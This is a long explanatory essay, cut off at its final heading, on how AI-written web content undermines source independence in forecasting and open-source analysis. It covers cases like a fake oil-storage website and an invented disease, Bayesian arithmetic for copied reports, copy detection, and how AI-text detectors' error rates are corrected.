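# How AI-Generated Content Contaminates the Evidence Used for Forecasting and Analysis

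## How AI-written text reaches analysts, forecasters and new models

Forecasters and analysts work mostly from second-hand evidence. An economist estimating next year's inflation, an intelligence officer tracking a foreign navy and a hobbyist estimating the probability of a coup all rely on public sources such as news reports, official statistics, company websites, research papers and polls. People wrote nearly all the prose in these sources until OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Language models, the programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT, now write a growing share, and some of what they write is made up.

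Evidence is contaminated when it includes AI-generated material that readers mistake for independent human evidence. This material can be accurate. For example, if a chatbot correctly summarises a central bank's announcement, an analyst who counts the summary as a second source for the announcement is still making a mistake. Complaints about "AI slop" tend to conflate whether a machine wrote a text with whether the text is wrong, which are separate questions.

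### What analysts and forecasters take from public sources

Spy agencies call this work open-source intelligence, or OSINT. The CIA's *IC OSINT Strategy Rollout* (2024) defines it as intelligence that meets a specific need and is "derived exclusively from publicly or commercially available information". The raw material is social media, public records, websites, news, and online pictures and videos, according to Kelly Ihme of the US Army War College in Small Wars Journal's *You Can't Spell PAI Without AI* (2025), where PAI stands for publicly available information. Analysts use this material to gauge public sentiment, monitor events and work out patterns of behaviour. Reporters and corporate security teams do much the same.

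All of them rely on the old rule that a claim is more believable when several independent sources agree on it. A source is independent if its report does not derive from another source already counted. Two people who each saw a car crash are independent sources, but if one only heard about it from the other, there is only one witness. To tell whether sources are independent, an analyst needs their provenance, the record of who made a text or image, when, and from what. How far to adjust a probability when sources turn out to share an origin is a separate question of arithmetic.

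Forecasters turn their reading into a number, such as a 20 per cent chance that a company raises its funding by December. The usual mark for such forecasts is the Brier score. Take the gap between the probability and the outcome, counting 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not, square it, and average over all N questions:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. A forecaster who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25 either way.

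### Models, crawls and retrieval

A language model is a program that computes which words are likely to follow a given text. Developers train it on an enormous collection of text, adjusting its internal numbers until its predictions improve. To write, the program picks a likely next word, adds it to the text, and repeats. This process produces fluent sentences on almost any subject, but no step checks whether the subject exists, so developers have to build such checks around the model.

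Much of the text used to train language models comes from web crawls, in which a program fetches a page, stores a copy and follows its links to other pages. Common Crawl, a nonprofit founded in 2007, runs the best-known public archive of crawled pages. The archive is free, holds more than ten petabytes and grows by about one crawl a month, usually of over two billion pages. Filtered Common Crawl text made up more than 80 per cent of the training material for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. The Mozilla Foundation found that at least 64 per cent of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 used a filtered version of the archive.

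Common Crawl decides which addresses to visit first largely by links, using a measure of how close a site is to the structural core of the web. It does not consider whether a page is true. The Mozilla Foundation (2024) pointed out that the archive is deliberately uncurated, so model builders train on filtered copies, though without much reflection on the archive's limits. The filters sort pages by language, remove duplicates and screen for quality, but a well-written page about a company that does not exist can pass all of them. The Mozilla Foundation also noted that a growing number of sites, including the New York Times, block the crawler from most or all of their pages, which presumably gives other sites a larger share of the archive.

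A model's training data stops at some date, so the model lacks information about later events unless someone supplies it. Retrieval systems supply it by searching a collection, often the live web, and giving the results to the model to use in its answer. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above ordinary search results, use retrieval and had over two billion monthly users by mid-2025, according to PPC Land's *The AI Slop Loop*. Forecasting systems also retrieve news, then have one or more language models estimate the probability or value of a future event. Retrieval is meant to tie answers to real sources. *The AI Slop Loop* relays the objection that these systems cannot reliably tell accurate sources from merely numerous ones, and so treat repetition as agreement. That objection is too sweeping, because search engines do weigh a site's reputation, although they judge reputation partly by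 links, which people can buy.

### One invented claim, from website to training set

In 2026, Justin Elliott, a reporter at the American newsroom ProPublica, was about to publish an investigation into the head of a Texas oil refinery startup. Weeks of research in lawsuits and property records had shown that the man struggled to fund a single project. *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral* (Elliott, 2026) recounts that the reporting team then opened the website of another company the man had incorporated, Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals. The site listed more than 850 employees and 28 million barrels of oil storage across six ports around the world.

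A language model had apparently written the claim. According to Elliott's full text, which Techdirt republished, the site's source code still contained a notice that a feature was missing and that the user could "request it in your next prompt". The domain registration led to a firm that sells an AI website builder for $2.99 a month. The company is a real legal entity, but its executives left no other trace online, and its Texas telephone numbers also appeared in listings for a baklava caterer, a taxi service and an obstetrician's office.

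A publisher needs only a domain to put AI-written text online, but some buy established sites. *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) describes Brown Brothers Media, whose owners buy legitimate news sites and turn them into content farms that run on AI, fake writers and plagiarism. The owners say they get 50 million page views a month. A purchased newspaper site comes with years of inbound links, and a crawler that ranks sites by links can't detect that the newsroom is gone.

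Once the page is up, crawlers can copy it. The Internet Archive, a library of old web pages, holds a copy of the Brownsville site from 16 April 2026. Common Crawl may also have one, and its stored files are permanent once written. If the owner took the site down, the claim would survive in any copy already made.

Google's AI Overview then described the company as a going concern when Elliott asked about it. When he searched for an award that the company claimed to have won, the Overview named Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals among the "recent notable recipients". The second answer very likely came from the same website as the first, though a hurried reader could mistake it for separate confirmation.

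Suppose a forecaster that month put the chance of the refinery startup raising its money by the end of the year at 20 per cent. The website's claim that the founder already runs six oil terminals makes the startup look like a better bet, so the forecaster raises the estimate to 60 per cent. If the startup doesn't raise the money, the Brier score on that question worsens from 0.04 to 0.36. If it does, for reasons unconnected with the imaginary terminals, the score improves from 0.64 to 0.16. Believing a fake can therefore improve a forecaster's score on a single question, and the harm shows reliably only over many questions.

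The Brownsville claim stopped there because the reporters rang the telephone numbers and found them dead, but a fake disease called bixonimania got further. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes how Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented it to see what chatbots would do. In early 2024 they put out two blog posts and two preprints (research papers posted without peer review) about it. By April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot was calling it an "intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini was attributing it to blue light. A few months at most is a short time for retraining a model, which suggests that the chatbots relied at least partly on retrieval. Some scientists then cited the preprints in their own papers, although the preprints credited funding to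 the Galactic Triad and at least one stated that it was made up.

Once a report cites a claim, the claim has a new and more respectable source. Nico Dekens, a Dutch open-source intelligence specialist, describes how this happens with a fake screenshot: one person shares it, a second account reposts it, people discuss it on Reddit, a content farm picks it up, an AI tool summarises all of this, and somebody cites the summary in a report. By then, he warns in *Evidence Poisoning*, the screenshot feels like "a cluster of evidence". The claim also tends to lose caveats at each step. A summary leaves out the "allegedly", and a translation adds a little interpretation.

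Finally, the next crawl gathers the original page, the content farm's article and the report that cited them, and developers train a new model on text filtered from that crawl. Claims learned in training are harder to check than retrieved ones, which usually come with a link the reader can follow. The model may repeat a learned claim with no link, or with a wrong one.

### Four kinds of material and three harms

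Brownsville and bixonimania did harm in the obvious way, by adding false content. Synthetic text can do damage of two other sorts without a single error in it. It can destroy the independence of sources, so that ten articles carry the evidence of one. It can also reduce variety. Models that learned from similar text tend to select the same facts and frame them alike, and the odd detail that only one local reporter noticed drops out. (Repeated training on such output can narrow later models in turn, one of the things that researchers call model collapse.)

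The size of each harm depends on the material. Accurate AI-written text, such as a paragraph that a model correctly drafts from a company's published results, adds nothing false. It does harm only when readers mistake it for separate reporting, or when there is so much of it that everything starts to read the same. The line between AI-written and human-written text is also not always clear. Ihme states at the end of her article that she used Google's Gemini to brainstorm and find initial sources, and that no AI wrote any of the text. Readers could not tell from the prose that a model had helped choose the sources.

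Careless invention is false content that nobody intended. CounterPunch's *When Algorithms Break the News* (2025) describes a chatbot that fabricated every story in a list of important news. It also fabricated all fifteen of the supposedly independent news organisations it credited, so the corroboration was false too. The form that troubles researchers most is the hallucinated citation, a model's invented reference to a work that does not exist. AI hallucinations also appear in professional publications. *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full* (Hale, June 2026) reported them in a publication about AI by the consultancy KPMG.

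People who deliberately fabricate text want analysts to find it. Dekens advises investigators to ask of any source, "Was this source manufactured to be found?" In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* described two influence campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian, that used fake journalists and a think tank as fronts. The Russian operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents. But according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), much of what their research centre published appears to have been original work by local employees in Latin America who did not know who was paying them. A tool that only detects AI-written text would have correctly classified that work as human-written and missed the deception.

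Machine rewrites of a true report can mislead analysts even when every version is accurate. A reporter establishes a fact, and a dozen sites run the article through a model and publish the result under their own names. An analyst who finds all thirteen articles has only one source, and searching for copied sentences no longer reveals this because the wording differs each time. The harm comes almost entirely from lost independence and variety, so checking each article for accuracy won't detect it.

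### What is new about it

Analysts had trouble with copied and circular evidence before language models existed. Newspapers have long printed press releases with a new first paragraph. Before the Iraq war, forged papers about uranium from Niger reached governments through several intelligence services. The reports seemed to corroborate one another because few people realised that they all relied on the same papers. In 2008 a student added a made-up claim to Wikipedia that the coati, a relative of the raccoon, was also known as the Brazilian aardvark. British newspapers and books from two university presses repeated the name, and could then be cited as sources for it.

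The difference lies in cost, volume and fluency. Burying a true story once took forgers, spokesmen and time. The Contrarian's *When the Newsroom Becomes a Server Farm* argues that chatbots have cut the cost of producing a plausible falsehood to almost nothing, while verifying the truth costs as much as before. That seems right for the writing itself, and $2.99 a month is a fair illustration. But placement still costs money. The Russian operators recruited staff on another continent and Brown Brothers Media buys whole news sites, so some of the expense has moved from producing the text to getting people to trust it.

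Ihme observes that false information takes at least as much effort to handle as useful information, and often more, so a large volume of it can take up analysts' time and hide a true report without contradicting it. The ProPublica team needed registry records, source code and telephone calls to assess one website, and nobody can do that for every page in a search result.

People used to filter out a lot of unreliable material without thinking about it, because it had bad grammar, broken formatting or strange phrasing. Fluent AI-written text removes that filter, and Dekens now tells analysts to stop treating polish as a sign of credibility. According to The Jerusalem Post's account of the October report, OpenAI assessed that AI gave the operators greater scale, efficiency, command of language and editorial ability. An Iranian operator can now submit clean English copy to a foreign editor,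 who can no longer rely on poor prose as a warning sign.

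## How contaminated sources distort a probability estimate

How much a report should change a forecaster's estimate depends on how often the same report would appear if the claim were false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, can be used to calculate how much contamination distorts that estimate.

Write H for the claim and E for the evidence. The rule gives P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E), and the same expression with "not H" in place of H gives the probability that the claim is false. Dividing one by the other cancels P(E):

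P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

The left side is the odds on the claim after the evidence, and the first bracket is the odds before it. The last bracket is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them. A probability of 20 per cent corresponds to odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. To convert back, the probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds.

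### Three reports, or one report three times

Suppose a forecaster starts with a probability of 20 per cent and finds a report with a likelihood ratio of 4. The odds rise from 0.25 to 1, which is a probability of 50 per cent. If three independent outlets each carry such a report, the odds become 0.25 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 16, or 94 per cent.

Now suppose that two of the three sites use a language model to rewrite every article from the third and publish the results. They would have published their rewrites whether the claim was true or false, so once the forecaster has seen the original, each rewrite has a likelihood ratio of 1. The three reports together justify a probability of only 50 per cent.

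A copy can add evidence if the copier is more likely to reproduce true stories than false ones. Suppose an editor checks stories before reprinting them, and reprints 90 per cent of the true ones and 60 per cent of the false ones. Her reprint has a ratio of 1.5 and raises the estimate from 50 to 60 per cent. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, opposed the idea that a novice should "go by the numbers" when experts disagree. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting heads is often a bad idea, but argues that the principle about non-independent opinions on which Goldman relied is not true in general. The editor's example supports Coady's view. An automatic rewriter, however, exercises no judgement, so its output adds no evidence.

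Analysts seldom know which reports are copies, and even a small chance of copying can lower an estimate considerably. Suppose three outlets report the same claim, and each had a probability of 0.8 of reporting it if it is true and 0.2 if it is false, which again gives a ratio of 4. If the reports are certain to be independent, the justified estimate is 94 per cent. It drops to 83 per cent if there is a 10 per cent chance that all three share one origin, and to 61 per cent if that chance is 50 per cent. Three outlets independently make the same error only 0.8 per cent of the time, whereas one outlet makes an error that the other two copy 20 per cent of the time. If the claim is false, copying is therefore a much more likely explanation of the agreement.

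Dependence can also be partial, as when several economists forecast inflation from overlapping data. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper bounds on their precision tend to be "remarkably low". In the simplest case, where n sources are equally accurate and every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ, they are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent sources. With a correlation of 0.5, ten sources are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and no number of sources is equivalent to more than two.

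### Circular citation on Wikipedia

The student who added the phrase "Brazilian aardvark" to Wikipedia assumed that somebody would notice the missing citation and flag his edit for removal. According to Wikipedia's article *Brazilian aardvark*, the phrase had not appeared online before, and about a year later he found it on hundreds of other websites. Unless some of those sites had checked it, together they were no stronger evidence than his one edit.

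Wikipedia sometimes cites a source that copied the claim from Wikipedia. Randall Munroe, who draws the webcomic xkcd, named this "citogenesis" in 2011. In 2009 somebody wrote on Wikipedia that the Casio F-91W watch was released in 1991, and the BBC repeated the error in 2011. Primary sources repeatedly confirmed that the correct year was 1989, but editors struggled to remove the error because the BBC is usually reliable. That changed in 2019, when an American television station covered the episode and editors could cite its report for the correct year.

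Dates can expose this kind of loop. In 2007 an editor wrote that people in northern Canada call a group of rabbits a "fluffle". The claim was gone from the article in 2010 and returned in 2015, citing a source from 2011. That source appeared four years after the original claim, so it couldn't count as independent confirmation. The same check works on AI-written pages with accurate dates, but many pages don't have them.

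### Finding copies by their mistakes

Computer scientists met the same problem when they tried to merge conflicting databases. In *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009), Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava treated shared errors as a sign of copying. A question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so two independent sources will often agree on the right answer but rarely on the same wrong one.

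Their formula is also a set of likelihood ratios, for the hypothesis that one source copies from another. In their main test, they assumed that sources err 20 per cent of the time, that each question has 100 possible wrong answers, and that a copier copies 80 per cent of its entries. Under these assumptions, each shared mistake multiplies the odds of copying by about 400, each shared correct answer by only 1.2, and each disagreement by 0.2.

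The test used 24,364 listings from 877 online bookshops to identify who wrote each book. On 100 books whose covers the researchers could compare, the most common answer was right 71 per cent of the time. The best version of their method, which accounted for copying, each shop's accuracy and similar spellings, was right 89 per cent of the time. A vote among only the ten most-copied shops was right 58 per cent of the time, so being copied often was a poor guide to quality. In a simulation, methods that gave accurate sources more weight but ignored copying did worse than a plain vote, because copies of a source made it look more accurate than it was.

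The algorithms in *Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015) can check thousands of sources in seconds on one server, so speed is no longer much of an obstacle. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) describes a harder limit, which is that looking for shared mistakes stops working when sources copy from a good source. An analyst with a dozen accurate rewrites of one accurate article has this problem, because the rewrites share no mistakes and the facts they share, at 1.2 apiece, are weak evidence of copying. These methods also need facts arranged in tables, which news articles rarely provide.

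### Synthetic reports that appear whether or not the claim is true

The extra reports discussed so far were all copies of genuine ones. Synthetic text can also appear when there is no genuine report to copy, for instance when a content farm has a model write about every company in an industry.

Suppose a genuine report appears with probability 0.4 if the claim is true and 0.1 if it is false. The ratio is 4, and one report takes the forecaster from 20 to 50 per cent as before. Now add a 0.2 chance that a synthetic report supporting the claim appears, whatever the truth and whether or not a genuine one exists. (The 0.2 is an illustration and not a measured share.) The forecaster cannot tell the two kinds apart and sees only whether there is at least one report:

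- If the claim is true, the probability of at least one report is 1 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.52.
- If the claim is false, it is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28.

The ratio falls from 4 to 0.52/0.28, about 1.86, and the justified estimate from 50 to about 32 per cent.

In this model, finding no report is equally informative with or without synthetic text. Without synthetic text, the ratio for finding no report is 0.6/0.9, or two-thirds, which lowers the estimate from 20 to about 14 per cent. With it, the ratio is (0.6 × 0.8)/(0.9 × 0.8), and the 0.8 cancels because the model assumes that, when no genuine report exists, a synthetic one is equally likely to appear whether the claim is true or false. The model also assumes that the forecaster finds any genuine report there is. If filler hid half of them, the search would come up empty with probability 0.8 for a true claim and 0.95 for a false one, even if the forecaster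 could recognise and discard all the filler. The ratio for an empty search would then be 0.84, making it much weaker evidence against the claim.

Contamination makes the forecasts worse in two ways here, and the Brier score can separate them. The table gives the average score over many questions of this kind, where the answer is yes for one in five.

| Forecaster | Estimate after a report | Estimate after silence | Average Brier score |
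|---|---|---|---|
| Clean sources | 50% | 14% | 0.143 |
| Contaminated sources, correct allowance | 32% | 14% | 0.153 |
| Contaminated sources, no allowance | 50% | 14% | 0.164 |
| Ignores all reports | 20% | 20% | 0.160 |

The increase from 0.143 to 0.153 reflects lost information, which a forecaster could recover only by telling genuine reports from synthetic ones. Overconfidence causes the further increase to 0.164, and using the right ratio avoids it. With these numbers, a forecaster who makes no allowance for synthetic reports would forecast better by ignoring the news.

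Two mathematical models of false news make a similar distinction. *How fake news can turn against its spreader* (Brody and Yuasa, 2025) describes a reader who becomes overconfident when someone secretly adds noise to a source the reader still trusts as much as before. *How to model fake news* (Brody and Meier, 2018) simulates voters who are unaware of fakes, voters who know there may be fakes but not when they appear, and an idealised group who can identify every fake. The second group discounted too much before any fake had appeared, then corrected for most of its effect once one had. Brody and Meier conclude that merely knowing fakes may be in circulation is a powerful antidote. That seems too hopeful, because the second group already knows what form a fake takes and how strong it is, and lacks only its timing, while a forecaster who has to guess the 0.2 knows less.

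A parallel dispute concerns video. The philosopher Don Fallis argued in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020) that realistic fakes reduce the information that all videos carry, including genuine ones. He compares the fakes to harmless king snakes with the colouring of venomous coral snakes. As the mimics become more common, the colouring becomes a less reliable sign of venom. Harris (2022), in *Real Fakes*, extends the argument to news and adds that only convincing fakes on a relevant subject have this effect, so invented sports stories need not make political reporting less informative. Atencia-Linares (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, replies that fakes may well produce more false alarms and still pose a negligible threat.

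Both sides can be right, because the size of the loss depends on how common synthetic reports are relative to genuine but mistaken ones. In the example, synthetic reports were twice as common. If their probability were 0.01 instead of 0.2, the likelihood ratio would be 3.7, close to the original 4, and the estimate after a report would be 48 per cent. The relevant rate is therefore the one for the kind of claim being assessed, which can be far from the rate for the web as a whole.

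### Trust in the wrong outlets

A forecaster also learns about the sources themselves, and contamination spoils that too. The best-known model comes from the philosophers Bovens and Hartmann. As Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, set it out, a source is either perfectly reliable or a randomiser, whose reports have nothing to do with the truth. Let r be the probability that the source is reliable and a the probability that a randomiser supports the claim. The likelihood ratio of a supporting report is then

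[r + (1 − r)a] / [(1 − r)a]

When *a* is one half, the ratio of 4 used above corresponds to 60 per cent trust in the source. If such a source supports a claim that the forecaster puts at 20 per cent, the claim's probability rises to 50 per cent, and trust in the source falls to about 38 per cent because a surprising report is also evidence that the source is unreliable.

Trust in a source recovers when other independent sources agree with it. If three independent sources of this sort all support the claim, trust in each rises to 71 per cent. If two of the three are mechanical rewrites of the other, trust in the original should stay at 38 per cent. A forecaster who mistakes the rewrites for confirmation will also overrate the original outlet's next report, giving it a likelihood ratio of 5.8 when 2.2 is justified.

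Randomisers are probably a poor model of AI-written text, however. A randomiser's answers vary when the same question is repeated, so a source that keeps giving one answer is probably not a randomiser. A language model can give the same false answer about a company every time. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, instead treats unreliable sources as systematically biased. On that assumption he rescues the principle, criticised by Bovens and Hartmann, that varied evidence supports a claim better than more evidence of one kind. His account fits language models better, and it supports the old practice of looking for a different kind of source, such as a property record or a telephone call, rather than a fourth article.

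### Fabrication aimed at one question

The calculations so far assumed that synthetic reports appear at the same rate whether the claim is true or false. That assumption fails when someone wants a particular answer. If the genuine reports stay the same, but an operator who wants people to believe the claim publishes a fake half the time regardless of the truth, a supporting report has a likelihood ratio of 1.27 and justifies a probability of 24 per cent.

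If the operator fabricates reports only when the claim is false, because true claims don't need fabricated support, a supporting report has a likelihood ratio of 0.73. It is then evidence against the claim and should lower the estimate to 15 per cent. The absence of a report slightly favours the claim and raises the estimate to 25 per cent. If the operator instead opposes the claim and fabricates only denials, supporting reports keep their full ratio of 4.

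No single discount for online material fits all of these cases. A discount that is right on average would overweight reports that suit the operator and underweight the rest. The forecaster has to ask who would gain from a false answer to this question and whether they have the means to plant one.

Merdes and colleagues compare Bovens and Hartmann's model with one by Erik Olsson, which allows for liars by letting a source be anywhere from perfectly reliable to consistently wrong. But a reader who allows for liars may mistake an honest source for a liar, especially when it reports something the reader already doubts. In the paper's simulations, neither model solved the problem of working out whom to trust from the reports alone.

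Brody and Meier define fake news by its bias, because a steady push in one direction can prevent people from discovering the truth, while unbiased noise only delays them. They simulated 100,000 elections in which voters were unaware of repeated, one-sided fake news, and the candidate who should have lost won about 30 per cent of the time. This figure depends on how strong and frequent they made the fake news, so it shows that the effect is possible but does not estimate its size.

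One-sided fakes can also move a reader's estimate in the opposite direction from the one intended. This can happen when a reader follows a strong genuine source and a weak contaminated one, and believes that the two tend to err in the same direction. If the weak source reports something extreme, the reader attributes it to error, infers that the strong source has probably erred the same way, and corrects in the opposite direction. Brody and Yuasa show that this happens when the weak source's signal-to-noise ratio is smaller than the strong source's ratio multiplied by the correlation between their errors. They recommend clear and strong true messages over denials. But the model oddly assumes that the reader knows exactly how the errors are related yet never suspects a fake, and the effect doesn't protect people who read only the contaminated source.

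Copy detection is a stronger defence, but it weakens when fabricators vary their output. Dong and colleagues simulated 25 ordinary sources and added falsifiers that all gave the same wrong answer to one question. When the falsifiers also copied one another's answers to every other question, even 1,000 of them could not overturn the true answer. When they copied only 80 per cent of their other answers and filled in the rest at random, about 500 could overturn it. When they copied 50 per cent, they looked independent and six were enough. Even at 80 per cent, four were enough if the falsifier they copied was right about everything else. A language model can easily generate such varied, mostly accurate answers.

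## Estimating the AI-written share when detectors make mistakes

To allow for AI-generated reports, a forecaster needs to know roughly how common they are, but web pages rarely identify who or what wrote them. Researchers therefore run large samples of text through detectors, programs that estimate from the wording alone whether a language model was involved. Detectors flag some human writing and miss some machine writing, so the share of pages they flag differs from the prevalence, the share that is really AI-written. Researchers who know how often a detector errs on a given kind of text can correct the overall share fairly well, but not the result for a single page.

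### How detectors work

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples. In *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, Emi and Spero (2024) describe how their company, Pangram Labs, built its commercial detector from a pool of about 28 million human documents, none later than 2021. They used language models to write "mirrors" of human texts. For example, they asked a model for a title for a human essay, then for an essay with that title. Because the two texts share a subject, the classifier has to learn to tell them apart by style. Most examples were so easy that the classifier soon stopped improving. The developers then ran it on more human documents, collected the ones it wrongly flagged as AI-written, generated mirrors of those and trained it again. This procedure, which they call hard negative mining, mainly reduces false alarms.

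Many texts are human drafts that a chatbot has revised. To train a classifier for these, Pangram applied 303 editing instructions to human texts and scored each result from 0 (human) to 1 (fully AI), according to how far the edit had moved it from the original. The classifier learns to predict that score from the edited text alone. A paragraph about the novelist Kazuo Ishiguro scored 0.52 after ChatGPT cleaned it up and 0.89 after a rewrite in Ishiguro's style. Pangram has also released a smaller model of this kind that anyone can download, which researchers call open Pangram.

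Binoculars, a free detector, needs no labelled examples. It relies on perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. Language models tend to pick likely words, so their writing usually has low perplexity. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, explain why this is not enough. If someone asks a chatbot for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist, the answer will surprise any model that hasn't seen the request, and perplexity alone would suggest a human author. Binoculars therefore divides by a second quantity, the cross-perplexity, which measures how surprising one model finds another model's predictions for the same text:

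Binoculars score = log perplexity / log cross-perplexity

An odd subject raises both quantities, so the ratio stays low if a machine wrote the text. The capybara passage scored 0.73, below the threshold of 0.901, so Binoculars correctly classified it as machine text. The US Constitution also scored below the threshold, at 0.76, because language models have more or less memorised it.

### From flagged share to prevalence

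Two numbers describe a detector's mistakes. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of AI texts it flags, and specificity (Sp) is the share of human texts it leaves unflagged. In a collection with prevalence p, the flagged share q consists of the AI texts that the detector catches plus the human texts that it wrongly flags:

q = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

Solving for p gives

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

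Epidemiologists use the same formula, the Rogan–Gladen correction, to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it makes mistakes. The formula works only if the detector flags AI text more often than human text.

If a detector with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.99 flags 20 per cent of a collection, the prevalence is 0.19/0.79, or about 24 per cent. The prevalence is higher than the flagged share because the AI texts the detector missed outnumber the human texts it wrongly flagged. If the same detector flags only 1.5 per cent, the prevalence is 0.005/0.79, or about 0.6 per cent. Human texts then account for about 1 percentage point of the 1.5, so about two thirds of the flags are false.

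A flag from this detector is strong evidence in both collections, with a likelihood ratio of 80 (0.80/0.01). But the probability that a flagged text is AI-written is 96 per cent in the first collection and only 34 per cent in the second.

When few texts are AI-written, the estimate depends almost entirely on the detector's false positive rate. The finance paper *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) applied the detector Pangram to 32,516 analyst reports from 2023 and 2024 and found AI-generated text in 105 of them, or 0.3 per cent. The paper chose Pangram because it can keep false positives at or below 0.5 per cent. At exactly 0.5 per cent, the detector would flag about 163 reports even if humans had written them all, so 105 flags would be no evidence that analysts used AI. Pangram claims a rate of 0.0041 per cent for its later version 4, according to The Decoder's *Pangram says its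 new AI text detector makes only one mistake*. At that rate, only one or two flags would be false positives, and nearly all of the 105 flagged reports would contain AI-generated text.

Small tests can't show which false-positive rate is right. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and its competitor GPTZero made no mistakes on 200 human texts, but a detector that wrongly flags 1.5 per cent of human texts would pass such a test about one time in twenty. When prevalence is high, sensitivity matters more. If the detector in the example caught only 60 per cent of AI texts instead of 80 per cent, a flagged share of 20 per cent would imply a prevalence of 32 per cent.

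### One page, or one site

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) mentions that the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review in October 2026, days after the award, because a journalist had reported that a commercial detector flagged nearly all of it. The writer denies using AI. To estimate the probability that the flagged story was AI-written, the judges would need to know how often writers submit AI-written stories and how often the detector flags human fiction of this kind. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) also distinguishes classifying a text as machine-like from certifying that a particular person wrote it.

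An analyst can assess a source more accurately by testing many of its pages. *DeGenTWeb* (He, Govindan and two co-authors, 2026) classifies a whole website from the spread of its pages' scores on the Binoculars detector. With one page per site, the method missed 15.2 per cent of the AI-dominated test sites and wrongly flagged 0.70 per cent of the human ones. With 15 pages, these rates fell to 1.5 and 0.12 per cent. More pages don't help if they all set off the detector for the same reason. For example, the method wrongly flagged a site that hosts the Bible.

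### Visokay and colleagues' corrected estimate

Visokay and colleagues provide the most thorough correction for the web as a whole. They used 71 crawls from Common Crawl, dated January 2019 to August 2026. Pages were eligible if they had at least 500 characters of main text after software removed menus and similar clutter, and 58 per cent of captured pages qualified. They counted a page as AI-generated if a language model wrote or revised its text.

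A simple random sample would contain few pages from the best-connected sites. The team therefore ranked the domains in each crawl by PageRank, which scores a site by the number and importance of the sites linking to it, and split them into six tiers. They aimed for 20,000 domains per crawl, taking all of the roughly 900 in the top tier and a random selection from the others, then picked pages at random within each domain. They ran open Pangram on all 5.1 million resulting pages and Binoculars on those with English text.

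To measure specificity, they used the 30 crawls from before January 2022, when AI had written very little of the web, and treated every flag as a mistake. They had set each detector's threshold so that it would flag about 1 per cent of human text in benchmark collections. On real web pages both detectors did worse, and their weak spots differed:

| Pages from before 2022 | Flagged by open Pangram | Flagged by Binoculars |
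|---|---|---|
| All English-only pages | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| .com | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| .gov | 3.4% | 4.7% |
| .edu | 2.2% | 4.9% |
| 500–900 characters | 3.7% | 6.9% |
| 1,800 characters or more | 5.9% | 1.3% |
| English plus another language | 28.5% | 2.8% |

Bilingual pages made up about a quarter of the eligible web, so open Pangram's false flags on them alone would have produced a flagged share of about 7 per cent when almost no pages were AI-written. The false flags cluster within sites, which suggests that page templates trigger them. The team also ran the paid Pangram 4 on 20,100 of the early pages. It flagged two, neither among the 1,593 that open Pangram had flagged, so open Pangram's early flags were almost certainly mistakes.

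The early crawls contain almost no AI text, so the team couldn't use them to estimate sensitivity. Instead, they used collections of texts with known authorship, leaving out any texts that overlapped with a detector's training data. Excluding those texts lowered open Pangram's estimated sensitivity on fully AI-generated English text from 0.90 to 0.73. Keeping them would have understated prevalence by roughly 20 per cent.

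The team then sorted the pages into cells by language, length, link tier and domain ending, and used a statistical model to estimate the prevalence in each cell for each crawl. The model allowed specificity to vary with all four attributes, but sensitivity to vary only between English and other languages. The team then averaged the cell estimates, weighting each by the cell's number of eligible pages in the whole crawl, to correct for the deliberate oversampling of well-connected sites. The estimated prevalence for August 2026 was about 24 per cent, with a 95 per cent credible interval of 22.9 to 24.4.

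That interval understates the uncertainty. After 2021, flags can rise because there is more AI text or because detectors wrongly flag more human text, and it is impossible to tell which from the flags alone. The model allows for this by letting each detector's error rates shift once after the control period. In a small pilot, the team instead let specificity drift from crawl to crawl. This fitted the data about as well as a single shift, but the final estimate ranged from 9 to 22 per cent, depending on how much drift they allowed.

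A second detector could help separate the two explanations, but Binoculars flagged AI web pages hardly more often than human ones, by the model's estimate. In the most recent crawls, it flagged only 8 to 13 per cent of the pages that open Pangram flagged. The headline figure therefore depends almost entirely on one detector.

### Pew's simpler count

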